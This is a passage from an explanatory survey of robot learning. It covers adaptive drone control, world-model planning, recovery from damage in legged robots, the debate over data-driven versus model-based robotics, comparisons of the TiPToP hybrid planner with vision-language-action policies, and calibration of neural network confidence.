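| Known physics, slow correction from accumulated error | 10.8 | 9.9 | 14.7 | 21.6 | 28.2 |
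| L1 adaptive control | 4.2 | 5.2 | 11.1 | 21.3 | 11.6 |
| INDI | 6.3 | 5.9 | 8.2 | 10.1 | 10.3 |
| Neural-Fly without learned features | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.9 | 11.2 | 12.1 |
| Neural-Fly with features from another drone | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.9 | 9.4 | 8.0 |
| Neural-Fly | 2.9 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 8.7 | 6.9 |

Neural-Fly was the most accurate controller in every wind tested, including speeds about twice as high as any in its training data. Compared with the same controller without learned features, it reduced the error by 42% in still air but by only 22% in a steady wind of 12.1 m/s. In varying wind the reduction was 43%, which fits the idea that the features help most when the force keeps changing. Outdoors, with less precise position data from GPS and a breeze of up to about 5 m/s, its average error was 7.5 centimetres.

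O'Connell and colleagues also prove that the position error shrinks exponentially to within a certain limit. The limit grows with measurement noise, with how fast the wind changes, and with *d* = *f* − *φa*, the part of the force that even the best coefficients cannot reproduce. The theorem does not give the size of *d* in a new situation. The training flights varied only the wind, so a failed motor might produce forces that no combination of the features matches. The motors must also be able to supply the correction. This drone's maximum thrust was 2.2 times its weight, and the researchers left flying near the motors' limits to later work.

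### Planning with a learned world model

Engineers have no good equation for what a camera will see after a gripper closes on a half-empty bag of crisps, but a robot can learn the whole predictive model for such tasks from recordings. Researchers disagree about which systems count as "world models". Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *A Step Toward World Models*, report that some reserve the term for video generators, while others emphasise predicting an abstract representation of the scene from an action. They suggest that the broader concept includes even VLAs, although a VLA need not produce any prediction that a planner could check.

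V-JEPA 2-AC, introduced in *V-JEPA 2* (2025), predicts abstract representations. A network pretrained on video turns each camera image into a 16 × 16 grid of feature vectors. A second network, the predictor, predicts the next grid from the current one, the gripper's current position and a proposed movement. The predictor learned from less than 62 hours of video of a Franka arm under human remote control, including failed attempts. Its training used no labels for the task or for whether the attempt succeeded.

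The robot uses the predictor for model-predictive control, which means repeatedly simulating candidate actions a short way ahead, carrying out the start of the best one and planning again. To grip a mug, it goes through these steps:

1. It encodes the current camera image and a goal image, which shows the gripper closed around the mug.
2. It draws several hundred candidate movements at random. Each consists of changes to the gripper's position, angle and opening.
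3. The predictor computes the grid that each candidate would lead to, *P*(*a*), and a program adds up the absolute differences from the goal's grid, *z*ᵍ. This gives the candidate's cost, ‖*P*(*a*) − *z*ᵍ‖₁.
4. The program keeps the cheapest candidates, draws new ones close to them, and repeats this several times.
5. The arm carries out the first action of the resulting plan. The camera then takes a new image, and the process starts again.

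In a timing test, each action took 16 seconds to compute with 800 candidates, ten rounds of refinement and a plan only one action long. The same search with Cosmos, a video-generating model, took four minutes per action with only 80 candidates.

A robot that plans again after every action can tolerate fairly crude predictions. In one test, the correct movement was 10 centimetres along one axis, but the movement that scored best was about 5 centimetres. Following that plan alone would leave the robot halfway, but it can take another picture there and move again. In three reaching tests, the arm got within 4 centimetres of its goal.

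The researchers tested V-JEPA 2-AC in two labs that did not appear in the training data, with ten trials of each task in each lab. The arm always succeeded when it only had to move to an empty position. It grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%, and it completed pick-and-place with the cup in 80% and with the box in 65%. For pick-and-place, the robot received two intermediate images, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination, so a person had already divided up the task. This may explain why moving the box worked more often than just grasping it. With so few trials, the percentages are rough.

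The system was sensitive to the camera's position because it had to infer from the image which way "left" or "forward" was for the arm, and the arm's base was often out of view. The researchers tried several positions by hand before they found one that worked for all the experiments. TiPToP avoids this problem by using a calibrated camera.

### Why small errors grow

To look further ahead, a planner feeds the model's prediction back in as the next input. Suppose each prediction adds an error of at most *e*, and each step multiplies any existing error by at most *L*. After *H* steps the error can be as large as

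*e*(1 + *L* + *L*² + … + *L*ᴴ⁻¹)

Suppose *e* is 1 millimetre and *H* is ten steps. For a mug sliding slowly across a table, *L* may be close to 1, and the errors add up to at most about 10 millimetres. For a tall glass starting to tip, a small error in the predicted lean grows at each step. If *L* is 1.5, the limit is 113 millimetres, enough to confuse a glass that stays up with one that falls. A learned model can do worse, because it predicts each step from its own slightly wrong predictions, which differ from the real images in its training data, so *e* may also increase.

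The search makes these errors more harmful. A planner that compares thousands of sequences will favour those whose outcomes the model overrates, so a more thorough search can lead to worse actions. For example, if the model wrongly predicts that a mug pushed at one particular angle will glide through a wine glass, a thorough search is likely to find that angle.

One remedy is to plan with several models. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, trained five networks on different random samples of the same data. Each network predicts a range of next states instead of a single one. Their planner, PETS, simulates 20 copies of the robot for each candidate sequence of actions, divides the copies among the networks, and averages the rewards. If a sequence scores 10 under one network and 2 under the other four,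 its average is 3.6, so it loses to a sequence that scores 5 under all five. Averaging gives no protection if all the networks make the same mistake, for instance because none of them had data on wine glasses.

On a simulated running robot, PETS needed an eighth as much experience as Soft Actor-Critic and 1/125 as much as PPO, two standard methods that learn a policy by trial and error without planning over a model. When Chua and colleagues compared PETS with simpler versions, a single network that predicted only one outcome did worst, and five networks that each predicted a range of outcomes generally did best. The method of carrying uncertainty forward through the steps made little difference. They ran all of these experiments in simulation.

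Another remedy is to train the model on its own predictions. V-JEPA 2-AC's training did this for two steps, and *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) extended it to ten. Its world models have up to 8 billion parameters, compared with about 300 million in V-JEPA 2-AC's predictor, and learned from 6,692 hours of activity by 12 types of robot.

Two-step and ten-step training gave different results in a simulated task where a kitchen appliance stood between the gripper and its target. The arm has to move around the appliance first, so a planner that only reduces the immediate distance to the goal gets stuck. With two-step training, smaller models often did better than larger ones. With ten-step training, results improved steadily with the amount of computation used in training, although models below 300 million parameters still left the gripper on the wrong side of the appliance.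 The ten-step version also used sharper images, so the longer predictions may not explain all of the improvement.

Larger models did not eliminate the error. Zholus and colleagues fitted a curve to the prediction error over nine steps and found that, with two-step training, the curve levelled off well above zero. Ten-step training lowered that level. Some abilities appeared only in the larger models. On a real Franka arm, models with at least 2 billion parameters kept the gripper closed after a grasp, while smaller ones often opened it by accident and dropped the object.

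The largest RoboJEPA model grasped objects in 67% of real trials, lifted them in 50% and completed pick-and-place in 27%. The last figure is well below V-JEPA 2-AC's, but RoboJEPA received only one image of the final state and had to work out the intermediate stages itself. Two VLAs in the same experiments did better at pick-and-place than at lifting. One, π0.5, completed 53% of the pick-and-place trials but none of the lifting trials, possibly because its training data seldom included the word "lift". Zholus and colleagues advise against comparing the VLAs directly with RoboJEPA, because the VLAs received written instructions and were trained differently.

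Neither world model changed its weights during these tests. Each new image corrected the starting point for the next prediction, but the learned rules for predicting an action's effects stayed the same. If the gripper's pads wore smooth and a mug slipped, the planner could try again, but the model would keep predicting a firm grip unless a few recent images revealed the change.

### When the robot's own body has changed

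Damage can make a robot's model of itself wrong. In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson built a robot that could update this model. It had four legs, eight motorised joints and two tilt sensors, but started without a description of how its parts were connected. The robot made a random movement and recorded how its body tilted. A program then searched for 15 simulated bodies that would have tilted in a similar way. To narrow them down, it looked for the movement for which their predictions differed most, and the robot made that movement next. After 16 rounds, the program used the most accurate simulated body to find a way of walking forward.

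So most of the trial and error took place in simulation. Bongard told Scientific American that a damaged planetary rover could not risk hundreds of thousands of physical trials, because it might "damage itself further or fall off a cliff".

When the researchers removed the lower part of one leg, the program restarted from its best model. It kept the layout of the limbs and adjusted only their sizes, found that one leg had become shorter, and devised a new gait. The real robot moved forward again, though not exactly as far as the model predicted, probably in part because friction is hard to simulate. The model could represent a shortened leg because leg length was one of its parameters. It had no parameter for a weak motor or an icy floor, so the program might have accounted for the strange movements these caused by estimating the wrong leg length.

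*Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) describes a six-legged robot that adapts to damage without diagnosing it. The robot carried a map of about 13,000 gaits, which a program had found by simulating millions of movements of the intact robot. The map classified gaits by the proportion of time each leg touched the ground. For each combination of these proportions, it stored the fastest gait found and its predicted speed. It therefore included gaits that hardly used the left middle leg, for example, although no one had specified in the program that this leg might break.

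When the robot's performance drops, it tries a promising gait for a few seconds and measures its speed with a depth camera. If the map predicted 0.30 m/s and the robot reaches only 0.05 m/s, the program lowers its prediction for that gait and, to a lesser extent, for similar ones. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the speed of each untested gait and how uncertain that estimate is. The program then chooses the next gait to test by balancing high predicted speed against high uncertainty. The robot stops testing once a gait's measured speed exceeds 90% of the highest speed the map still predicts for any gait.

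Cully and colleagues compared the results with a standard hand-designed gait, which moved the intact robot at 0.24 m/s. The speeds after adaptation are medians.

| Damage | Standard gait (m/s) | After adaptation (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |

The robot typically adapted to this damage in eight trials and 66 seconds, though the slowest runs took a little over two minutes. The method also worked on an eight-jointed arm that had to drop a ball into a bin. Across 14 combinations of stuck and misaligned joints, the arm usually found a working position in less than 30 seconds.

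Because the robot only measures how well each gait works, this method can cope with an unpowered leg as easily as with a missing one. But the trials only change the map's predictions and do not add new gaits, so if the damage rules out every gait that the program found for the intact body, the robot has nothing suitable to choose. The map is also specific to one measure of success. A robot that has found a fast limp has not learned which leg is broken, so it cannot calculate whether it could still climb a step. An accurate model of its body would let it do that.

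Testing gaits also takes space, and a fast gait can carry the robot into a wall. *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery* (Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and Mouret, 2016) presents a method that takes the surroundings into account and lets the robot learn while it continues its task. In experiments, damaged robots recovered most of their ability to move among obstacles without human help. The method still chooses from behaviours generated in advance with a simulator of the intact robot.

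## Do hybrid robots adapt better than end-to-end ones?

Whether hybrid robots adapt better than end-to-end ones has so far depended on the task. An explicit model can help a robot recombine its skills for a new goal, or find another way to walk after losing a leg. In the most direct test, a hybrid coped better than a vision-language-action model (VLA) with clutter, unusual instructions and tasks of several steps, but the robot only had to pick objects up and put them down. Large trained policies have folded T-shirts and made beds in unfamiliar conditions, and that hybrid has no planning operators for either job. Many roboticists still expect end-to-end policies to do better in the long run, because a network with enough varied data would not need anyone to supply a model.

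### The case for data and the case for models

In May 2025, the IEEE International Conference on Robotics and Automation in Atlanta closed with a debate on whether "data will solve robotics and automation". Ken Goldberg of UC Berkeley moderated. Animesh Garg, Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake argued for data, while Aude Billard, Leslie Kaelbling and Frank Park argued for models. *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025), published that August, is a written version of the debate.

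Accounts of Garg's position differ slightly. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* describes him as favouring a hybrid, while *Will Data Solve Robotics?* (2025), a roboticist's notes on the video, summarises his speech in favour of data. The difference is probably due to the format, in which the three speakers on each side had three minutes each to argue an assigned position before moving towards their personal views in the discussion. According to the notes, all six respect hybrid approaches, so their opening speeches were more extreme than their opinions.

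Rus argued that physics provides clean models only for controlled environments. Some jobs, such as folding laundry or working safely beside a person on an assembly line, are too unpredictable for a model built from first principles. Her group at MIT puts sensors on volunteers while they chop vegetables and pour liquids, then trains robots on the recordings, which include what people do when an ingredient slips. Tedrake described a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples of different sizes and firmness. As his team added demonstrations from more tasks, the robot began to recover from mistakes in ways that engineers previously had to program. Garg thinks that for complex tasks, researchers need a lot of empirical results before they can build good models, and that starting from all the constraints will lead to "analysis paralysis".

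Billard replied that real-world robot data is scarce while the tasks vary endlessly. She judges an example by how much new information it adds, so she considers simply collecting more wasteful. Park objected to the cost of computing and of the human labour behind the demonstrations. He also worried about rare events, because a network that handles 99% of situations can still cause a catastrophe in the remainder, for example in a self-driving car. He wanted engineers to build in existing knowledge of motion and force from physics and biology. Kaelbling warned that without models, engineers risk "systems that work, until they suddenly don't". She described intelligence as a combination of prior knowledge and data, which leaves the question of how much of each a robot needs.

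Someone in the audience asked about synthetic data, which complicates both sides' arguments. A simulator is an explicit model, so a policy trained on simulated data has also learned from a model, even if the finished robot never uses one.

### The 100,000-year data gap

Goldberg's own argument is mainly about timing. In *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025), he estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the data behind a large vision-language model. To train a robot in the same way, engineers need video paired with the motor commands that produced the movements. The largest such dataset he knew of contained about one year of data, which many robots and operators had collected in less than a year. At that rate, he writes, a general-purpose robot with a ChatGPT-sized training set is 100,000 years away.

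The calculation assumes that a robot needs as much data as a language model. It might need less, because a VLA starts from a network that has already learned from images and text. Goldberg thinks it will need more, and described training robots as much more complex in a UC Berkeley News interview that appears in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025). The calculation also assumes a fixed rate of collection. If 10,000 robots worked round the clock, they would record 100,000 years of activity in ten years, although recordings of the same few movements would have limited use.

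Goldberg considers two cheaper sources of data and finds both unreliable for handling objects. Simulation works well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips. But whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it can depend on a difference of less than a millimetre, and on friction that nobody can measure accurately. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, much of it showing people using their hands, but computer vision cannot yet recover precise finger movements from it.

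He therefore proposes starting with what he calls "good old-fashioned engineering", meaning modular methods based on geometry and physics. These could make robots reliable enough for companies to buy, and the robots would then collect data as they work. His examples are Waymo's taxis and Ambi Robotics' package-sorting machines. Ambi's machines collected 22 years of data in four years while sorting more than 100 million packages. He co-founded Ambi, so he knows its methods well but is not neutral. His account of Waymo's mixture of methods relies on what others have told him.

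Goldberg expects end-to-end learning to surpass engineering eventually, and in the interview with UC Berkeley News he ruled out humanoid surgeons and butlers only for the next ten years. *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, an essay by a roboticist who used to favour planning and modular methods, is more optimistic about the pace. It credits two projects, ALOHA and UMI, with making data collection cheap. A complete four-armed Mobile ALOHA kit costs a little over $30,000, about the price of a single arm when the roboticist was a graduate student. The essay predicts that human demonstrations will eventually run out and that robots will then have to learn from their own practice.

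### TiPToP against a VLA

These forecasts are hard to test, but researchers can compare today's robots on the same tasks. Shen and colleagues compared TiPToP, the hybrid that served the peanut butter crackers, with π0.5-DROID, a version of Physical Intelligence's VLA π0.5. π0.5-DROID was further trained on 350 hours of demonstrations from DROID, a standard research set-up with a Franka arm. TiPToP used no robot training data. Both systems received the same instruction and starting arrangement in each of 28 tabletop scenes, and each made 165 attempts in total.

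| Type of scene | Example | TiPToP | π0.5-DROID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Put the marker on the tray | 22 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
| With distracting objects | Put the figs, but not the other items, on the plate | 27 of 45 | 12 of 45 |
| Semantic | Put the largest toy on the plate | 26 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| Multi-step | Put the coloured cubes in the bowl | 23 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| All | | 98 of 165 | 55 of 165 |

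The VLA's lead on simple tasks comes from one simulated scene, where it put a banana in a bin in nine of ten attempts and TiPToP never succeeded. TiPToP models the banana's shape with a convex hull, which fits it badly. Without that scene, TiPToP would lead by 22 to 18. The VLA also did better when objects slipped. It put the red cubes on a plate in all five attempts because it could try again after a bad grasp. TiPToP cannot retry, and it succeeded once.

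TiPToP's large lead in the semantic scenes is weak evidence that planning helps, because Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 identifies the largest toy and the plate that matches it before the planner starts. Shen and colleagues attribute much of TiPToP's lead among distracting objects to the same step. A VLA might also do better if the same vision-language model specified which object to move and where. The multi-step scenes test the planner more directly, since the robot had to put several movements in a workable order and sometimes clear an obstacle first.

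Most of the multi-step results come from the group that built TiPToP. A University of Pennsylvania team, whose members also co-authored the paper, ran 15 of the 28 scenes on its own robot. TiPToP succeeded in 42 of 75 attempts and the VLA in 27. In eight scenes on the designers' robot at MIT, TiPToP succeeded in 28 of 40 attempts and the VLA in 9. In the five simulated scenes, which the paper credits to an MIT author, TiPToP succeeded in 28 of 50 attempts and the VLA in 19.

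The choice of scenes explains at least part of the difference. Five of the designers' eight scenes were multi-step, but only one of the 15 in Pennsylvania was. In that scene, putting AirPods in a cup, the VLA won by three successes to one. Five attempts are too few to prove much, but the evidence for TiPToP's advantage on multi-step tasks still has hardly any outside confirmation.

TiPToP's successful attempts were also faster than the VLA's in five of the six scenes that Shen and colleagues timed, and equally fast in the sixth. TiPToP put crackers on a tray in about 15 seconds, including seven for perception and planning. The VLA, which often hovered over an object or repeated a grasp, took 32.

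### A larger benchmark and a list of failures

MolmoSpaces, a simulated benchmark of household tasks, provides a much larger sample. Shen and colleagues ran TiPToP on its nine picking and placing tasks, with 1,000 attempts at each. TiPToP succeeded in 46.1% of attempts overall, the best result for any system that had not trained on data from the benchmark's own simulators. MolmoBot, a VLA that had trained on such data, succeeded in 60.1%. TiPToP beat it only at placing one object next to another, by 38.0% to 28.7%. An attempt counted as successful if the robot reached the goal at any moment, even if it then knocked the object away.

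The 165 direct comparisons in the tabletop scenes might have been much closer if Shen and colleagues had used a stronger VLA, WALL-OSS-0.5, instead of π0.5-DROID. On the MolmoSpaces benchmark, π0.5-DROID succeeded in 13.6% of attempts, while WALL-OSS-0.5 reached 41.3% without training on the simulator data. TiPToP led WALL-OSS-0.5 by about five percentage points overall, but lost to it on the basic versions of both picking and pick-and-place.

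TiPToP's advantage over WALL-OSS-0.5 was larger when the benchmark randomised the camera. TiPToP picked up the object in 47.8% of those attempts and WALL-OSS-0.5 in 30.1%, whereas their scores on two other variants of the picking task were within about two percentage points of each other. This fits TiPToP's design, which calculates where objects are from the camera's calibrated position, so a new viewpoint changes a known input to that calculation. A VLA must instead have learned how the same scene looks from different viewpoints.

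In another 173 trials on their own robot, Shen and colleagues traced each of TiPToP's 55 failures to a part of the system:

| Source of the failure | Failures |
|---|---|
| Missed or unstable grasps | 31 |
| Wrong object shapes | 13 |
| Vision-language model missing or misplacing an object | 6 |
| Planner finding no plan in time | 5 |

Most of TiPToP's failures began with the grasps, often ones the grasp network had scored highly, or with shapes the system had to guess from a single viewpoint. The planner was rarely the cause. An unfamiliar object is therefore likely to cause trouble for TiPToP through its networks, each of which has its own training distribution. The modular design makes such problems easier to fix, because engineers can replace the grasp network without retraining the vision-language model or changing the planner.

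### Familiar skills in new combinations

An end-to-end policy can fail on a new task even when it has practised every part of it. *AC-VLA* (Peng, Peng et al., 2026) trained π0.5 on four real tasks with a banana and chewing gum. The banana always went on a plate, and the gum always went in a pulp tray. The robot succeeded in 93.7% of its attempts at these tasks, but success fell to 35% when the destinations were swapped. For a planner like TiPToP's, the swap only changes the goal from On(banana, plate) to On(banana, tray).

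The same thing happened in simulation. On LIBERO, a common set of tabletop tasks, all five of the existing VLAs in the comparison succeeded in more than 90% of attempts. On new combinations of the same skills, they succeeded in 0% to 58%. A high score on familiar tasks was therefore a poor guide to how well a policy could recombine those skills.

Peng and colleagues identify two causes. The policy had learned complete movements, without separating "grasp the banana" from "put it on the plate". It also depended heavily on the robot's wrist camera, which shows the object close up during a grasp. In training, that view had always been paired with the same destination. When π0.5 had to put cream cheese on a stove in simulation, its attention during placement stayed on the bowl where the cheese had gone in training.

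They corrected both problems by changing the training. A language model split each instruction into steps, and a program cut the recordings wherever the gripper opened or closed or the arm slowed down. The policy then learned from both the complete recordings and the pieces, with the wrist camera's view hidden during placing. Success on the swapped real tasks rose from 35% to 82.5%, while success on the familiar ones fell by five percentage points. The complete recordings were still necessary. In simulation, a policy that learned only from the pieces succeeded in 61.4% of familiar tasks, down from 97.4%, because it lost track of longer sequences.

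This somewhat supports people who favor learning from data, because the network's architecture stayed the same and the finished robot did not need a planner. But the improvement came from dividing tasks into reusable steps, which is how a planner represents them. Peng and colleagues add that the gap may become negligible if the training set is large enough to cover most pairs of objects and destinations.

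Changes in appearance reduce performance less than changes in the task. In *VLA-REPLICA*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of change with a cheap robot arm inside a photographer's light box. They trained seven policies on 500 demonstrations of ten tasks and ran each policy five times per task. They then changed eight of the tasks, mostly by using objects with new colours or shapes or by asking for a different number of repetitions.

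Huang and colleagues conclude that three of the VLAs did about as well with new colours and shapes as with familiar ones. This is true of π0, an older relative of π0.5, which succeeded in 11 of 25 runs in both conditions. But π0.5, the best policy overall, fell from 17 successes in 25 runs to 12. The drop could be partly chance, but it does not support the idea that new colours and shapes do not hurt performance.

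The policies did much worse at counting. The demonstrations showed the robot pressing a button once or three times, and no policy succeeded when told to press it two, four or five times. When told to shake a pepper pot twice, the policies kept shaking and did not put it down. Even with familiar numbers, π0.5 succeeded in only 5 of 15 runs across the three counting tasks, so the new numbers were only part of the problem. The policies could not keep track of what they had already done, which a program could do by storing the count in an explicit state.

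Newer policies seem to cope fairly well with visual changes. LIBERO-Plus is a version of LIBERO that changes the camera viewpoint, lighting, background and other conditions. *StellaVLA* (StellarEdge AI technical team, 2026) reports success rates of 98.8% on LIBERO and 85.1% on LIBERO-Plus. Its policy uses a recorded demonstration of a similar task as a guide, with written descriptions of the steps and movements, without needing to change its weights. On VLA-Arena, a benchmark that changes the task itself, it scored 0.63 out of 1, compared with 0.44 for π0.5. These are a company's own results, but they show why we should not assume that a weakness of one VLA is permanent or shared by all VLAs.

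Robots make other kinds of mistakes on longer tasks. Rasouli, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments*, examined a VLA built on π0.5 that won a 2025 competition with 50 simulated household tasks. When they reran it with the published weights and random seeds, its scores on three tasks differed from the official ones by more than 27%. They suspect that small random differences in the simulator's lighting and shadows changed what the robot did.

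Eight robotics experts then watched recordings of 500 trials. Failed grasps were the most common problem, as they were for TiPToP. The robot also often ran into furniture, and sometimes it picked up an object in each hand before opening the cupboard where they belonged. A planner would rule this out if it had a precondition that opening a door requires an empty hand. Other mistakes would be harder for a planner to prevent. The robot put a chicken on a shoe rack and a shoe in the fridge, and a hybrid would do the same if its language model set that goal.

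### What larger training sets have achieved

The strongest results for learning from data come from companies. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* describes π0.7, a successor to π0.5. Physical Intelligence reports that π0.7 alone matches its earlier specialised models at folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes. π0.7 also folded T-shirts with a two-armed UR5e robot in 80% of attempts, although the company had no recordings of that robot folding anything. The company says experienced operators did about as well the first time they tried the task with that robot by remote control.

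TiPToP also transferred to a UR5e arm without new demonstrations, but only with the skills for which engineers had written operators. Rus had tasks like folding in mind in the debate. A T-shirt has no fixed shape, so the planner's usual constraints on grasps and positions do not describe how it will fall.

Physical Intelligence attributes the results mostly to how it trained π0.7. It labelled the recordings with the quality and speed of the demonstration, among other things, so that the model could also learn from failed or slow attempts. Without the quality labels, adding lower-quality recordings made the model worse, but with them it kept improving as the dataset grew. This supports Billard's point that more data is not automatically better, though the company addressed the problem by labelling the data rather than building an explicit model.

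Physical Intelligence's main example of π0.7 recombining skills is more doubtful. On its own, the model failed to put a sweet potato in an air fryer, but it succeeded when a person instructed it step by step. The company says it found only two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer in its own training data, plus some from the public DROID dataset. The Decoder found that the DROID video shows a robot arm opening an air fryer's drawer and placing a bottle inside, which is very close to the supposedly new task.

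Physical Intelligence calls the DROID recordings "quite different" from what its robot did, but concedes that with such a large and varied dataset, it can hardly tell which tasks are truly new. It believes the distinction doesn't matter in practice, because transferring a skill from a similar situation is also useful.

The distinction matters for predicting where the robot will fail. π0.7 has a reasonable chance with an appliance it has never encountered if it can freely recombine opening, grasping and placing. If it needs a close match in its training data, its success with the air fryer is weak evidence about how it would do with other appliances. Peng and colleagues' swapped destinations are a clearer, though small-scale, test of recombination, because the researchers knew which combinations their demonstrations contained. The air fryer result is also harder to interpret because a person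 had worked out the sequence of steps and coached the policy, which only had to carry them out.

Figure, a maker of humanoid robots, reports a test in more realistic surroundings. According to Gulf News, the company tried its Helix 2.5 network in 30 San Francisco Bay Area homes that had contributed no training data, and Figure says it did not adapt the network to any of them. The robot had to tidy a living room, fold towels and put them away, and make a bed. It completed 56% of the tasks, but only 9% with an otherwise comparable network that had not been pretrained on Figure's dataset of human behaviour.

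If those figures hold up, data about people can replace some of the robot data that Goldberg considers missing. But the figures come from the company and have not been peer reviewed, and a 56% success rate is far below what a household would accept. The comparison also measures only the value of the pretraining, and Figure did not test a hybrid in the same homes.

### Task choice, feedback and mixed designs

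Nobody has yet tested both designs on the full range of tasks a home robot should do. The 28 scenes in the TiPToP study involved moving objects from one place to another, which TiPToP's planner handles well. Shen and colleagues also left out MolmoSpaces' opening and closing tasks because TiPToP does not support them. If they had included folding towels, TiPToP would have scored zero. The published examples of π0.7 and Helix 2.5, meanwhile, include few tasks that depend on tight geometric constraints, such as packing a box whose items fit in only one arrangement.

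Feedback also explains some of the differences. TiPToP does not look again after planning, whereas π0.5-DROID keeps reacting to new images, which is why it could recover when a red cube slipped. But a hybrid can also take a new picture and plan again after every action, as V-JEPA 2-AC does. Shen and colleagues suggest that TiPToP could rerun its perception and planning after each pick-and-place step, which might recover many of the 31 failed grasps. That would slow the robot down, since perception and planning took between 7 and 21 seconds in the scenes they timed.

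They also suggest dividing long tasks between the two systems, which tend to fail in different ways. A VLA could open a drawer, TiPToP could pack it, and the VLA could close it again.

π0.7 has moved towards a mixed design from the other direction. While the robot is working, a second, smaller network generates pictures of how the next step should end, and π0.7 uses them as a guide. The Decoder calls this second network a world model. It has a different role from V-JEPA 2-AC's predictor, which a program uses to compare proposed movements before the arm moves. π0.7's pictures give the policy an intermediate goal, but as The Decoder describes the system, nothing checks beforehand whether a particular movement would achieve it.

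Comparing complete robots therefore reveals little about the value of an explicit model, because TiPToP and π0.5-DROID also differ in their training data, cameras, language models and use of feedback. A better experiment would keep all of these the same and remove only the explicit model. O'Connell and colleagues did the reverse with their drone, keeping the physics model and removing the learned features. An equivalent test for household robots could give TiPToP and a VLA the same goals from the same vision-language model, and let both retry failed grasps.

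## How can a network represent its own uncertainty?

TiPToP's grasp network often gave high scores to grasps that then failed, so the scores gave the planner little basis for picking others. Similarly, networks that label objects produce a probability with every label, but this probability does not measure what the network has failed to learn.

Such a network first computes a raw score, or logit, for each label it knows. A function called softmax then converts the logits *z* into probabilities:

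*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

If the logits are 5 for "mug", 1 for "bowl" and 0 for "plate", the probability of "mug" is about 98%. The three probabilities always add up to 100%, so the network divides the full 100% among these labels even when the camera shows a gravy boat. Training adjusts the network's weights until the probabilities fit the training photographs. The formula still returns probabilities for an object unlike anything in those photographs, but nothing in training made them accurate.

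A probability of 50% for "mug" is also ambiguous. The training set may have contained hundreds of cups without handles, half of them labelled "mug", or it may have contained nothing similar, and two logits happened to come out equal. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) write in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that researchers long treated uncertainty as almost synonymous with ordinary probability, which does not distinguish these situations. A single set of probabilities can describe how variable the right answer is. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) explain in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* that such a set cannot also express how close its probabilities are to the true ones.

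### Calibration and temperature scaling

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the observed frequency of being right. To measure it, an engineer can group a network's predictions by confidence and count how many were correct. Here is an invented example with 1,000 predictions:

| Stated confidence | Predictions | Correct | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 58 | 58% |
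| 80% | 200 | 150 | 75% |
| 95% | 700 | 595 | 85% |

This network is overconfident, especially in the group where a robot would be most likely to act without checking. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size. Here it is 0.1 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.7 × 10 = 8.2 percentage points. The result depends on how the engineer defines the groups, and according to *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), it can be substantially biased.

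Good calibration is also not enough to make a confidence score useful. In total, 803 of the 1,000 predictions were correct. A network that gave every prediction a confidence of 80.3% would be perfectly calibrated, but a robot could not use that number to tell a correct prediction from an incorrect one.

The standard correction for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues described in 2017. It divides every logit by one number, the temperature *T*, which engineers choose to fit labelled examples held back from training. With *T* = 2, the logits 5, 1 and 0 become 2.5, 0.5 and 0, and the probability of "mug" drops from 98% to 82%. "Mug" still has the highest probability, so the network's answer does not change.

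*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared 19 ways of estimating uncertainty, most of them on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Temperature scaling greatly reduced the calibration error there, but it did not improve on the unmodified network's AUROC, the chance that a random wrong prediction gets a higher uncertainty than a random right one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

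The examples used to choose *T* usually resemble the training data, so the correction may not suit a robot that moves to a new kitchen. Ovadia and colleagues reported in 2019 that calibration commonly degrades under distribution shift, and newer studies mostly agree. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that corrections made after training helped on familiar and mildly corrupted images but could make calibration worse under severe shifts. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested networks for satellite images, using clear images to choose the temperature. Temperature scaling barely changed one network's calibration error under heavy cloud, which was 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after.

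A network's confidence can also be too high or too low. According to *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026), an ordinary classifier typically becomes somewhat overconfident under shift, while large models that match images with text, such as CLIP, can be underconfident. A temperature above 1 would help the classifier but make CLIP's underconfidence worse.

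Mucsányi and colleagues found an exception to the general pattern on ImageNet, where calibration held up when they corrupted the photographs, although they show this only for the mildest of five levels of corruption. Even at the most severe level, where accuracy fell below 25%, wrong predictions received higher uncertainty scores than right ones almost as reliably as before. On CIFAR-10, a much smaller collection with ten categories, both calibration and this ranking deteriorated. They suggest that the variety of ImageNet's photographs may explain the difference. For a robot with similarly broad training, it may therefore be safer to use confidence to choose between two grasps than to treat a confidence of 95% as a 95% chance of being right.

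### Many functions that fit the same data

Suppose every mug in a training set had a handle and was taller than it was wide, while every bowl was low and had no handle. One network could learn to recognise mugs by their handles and another by their height. Both would label every training photograph correctly, but they would disagree about a tall cup without a handle.

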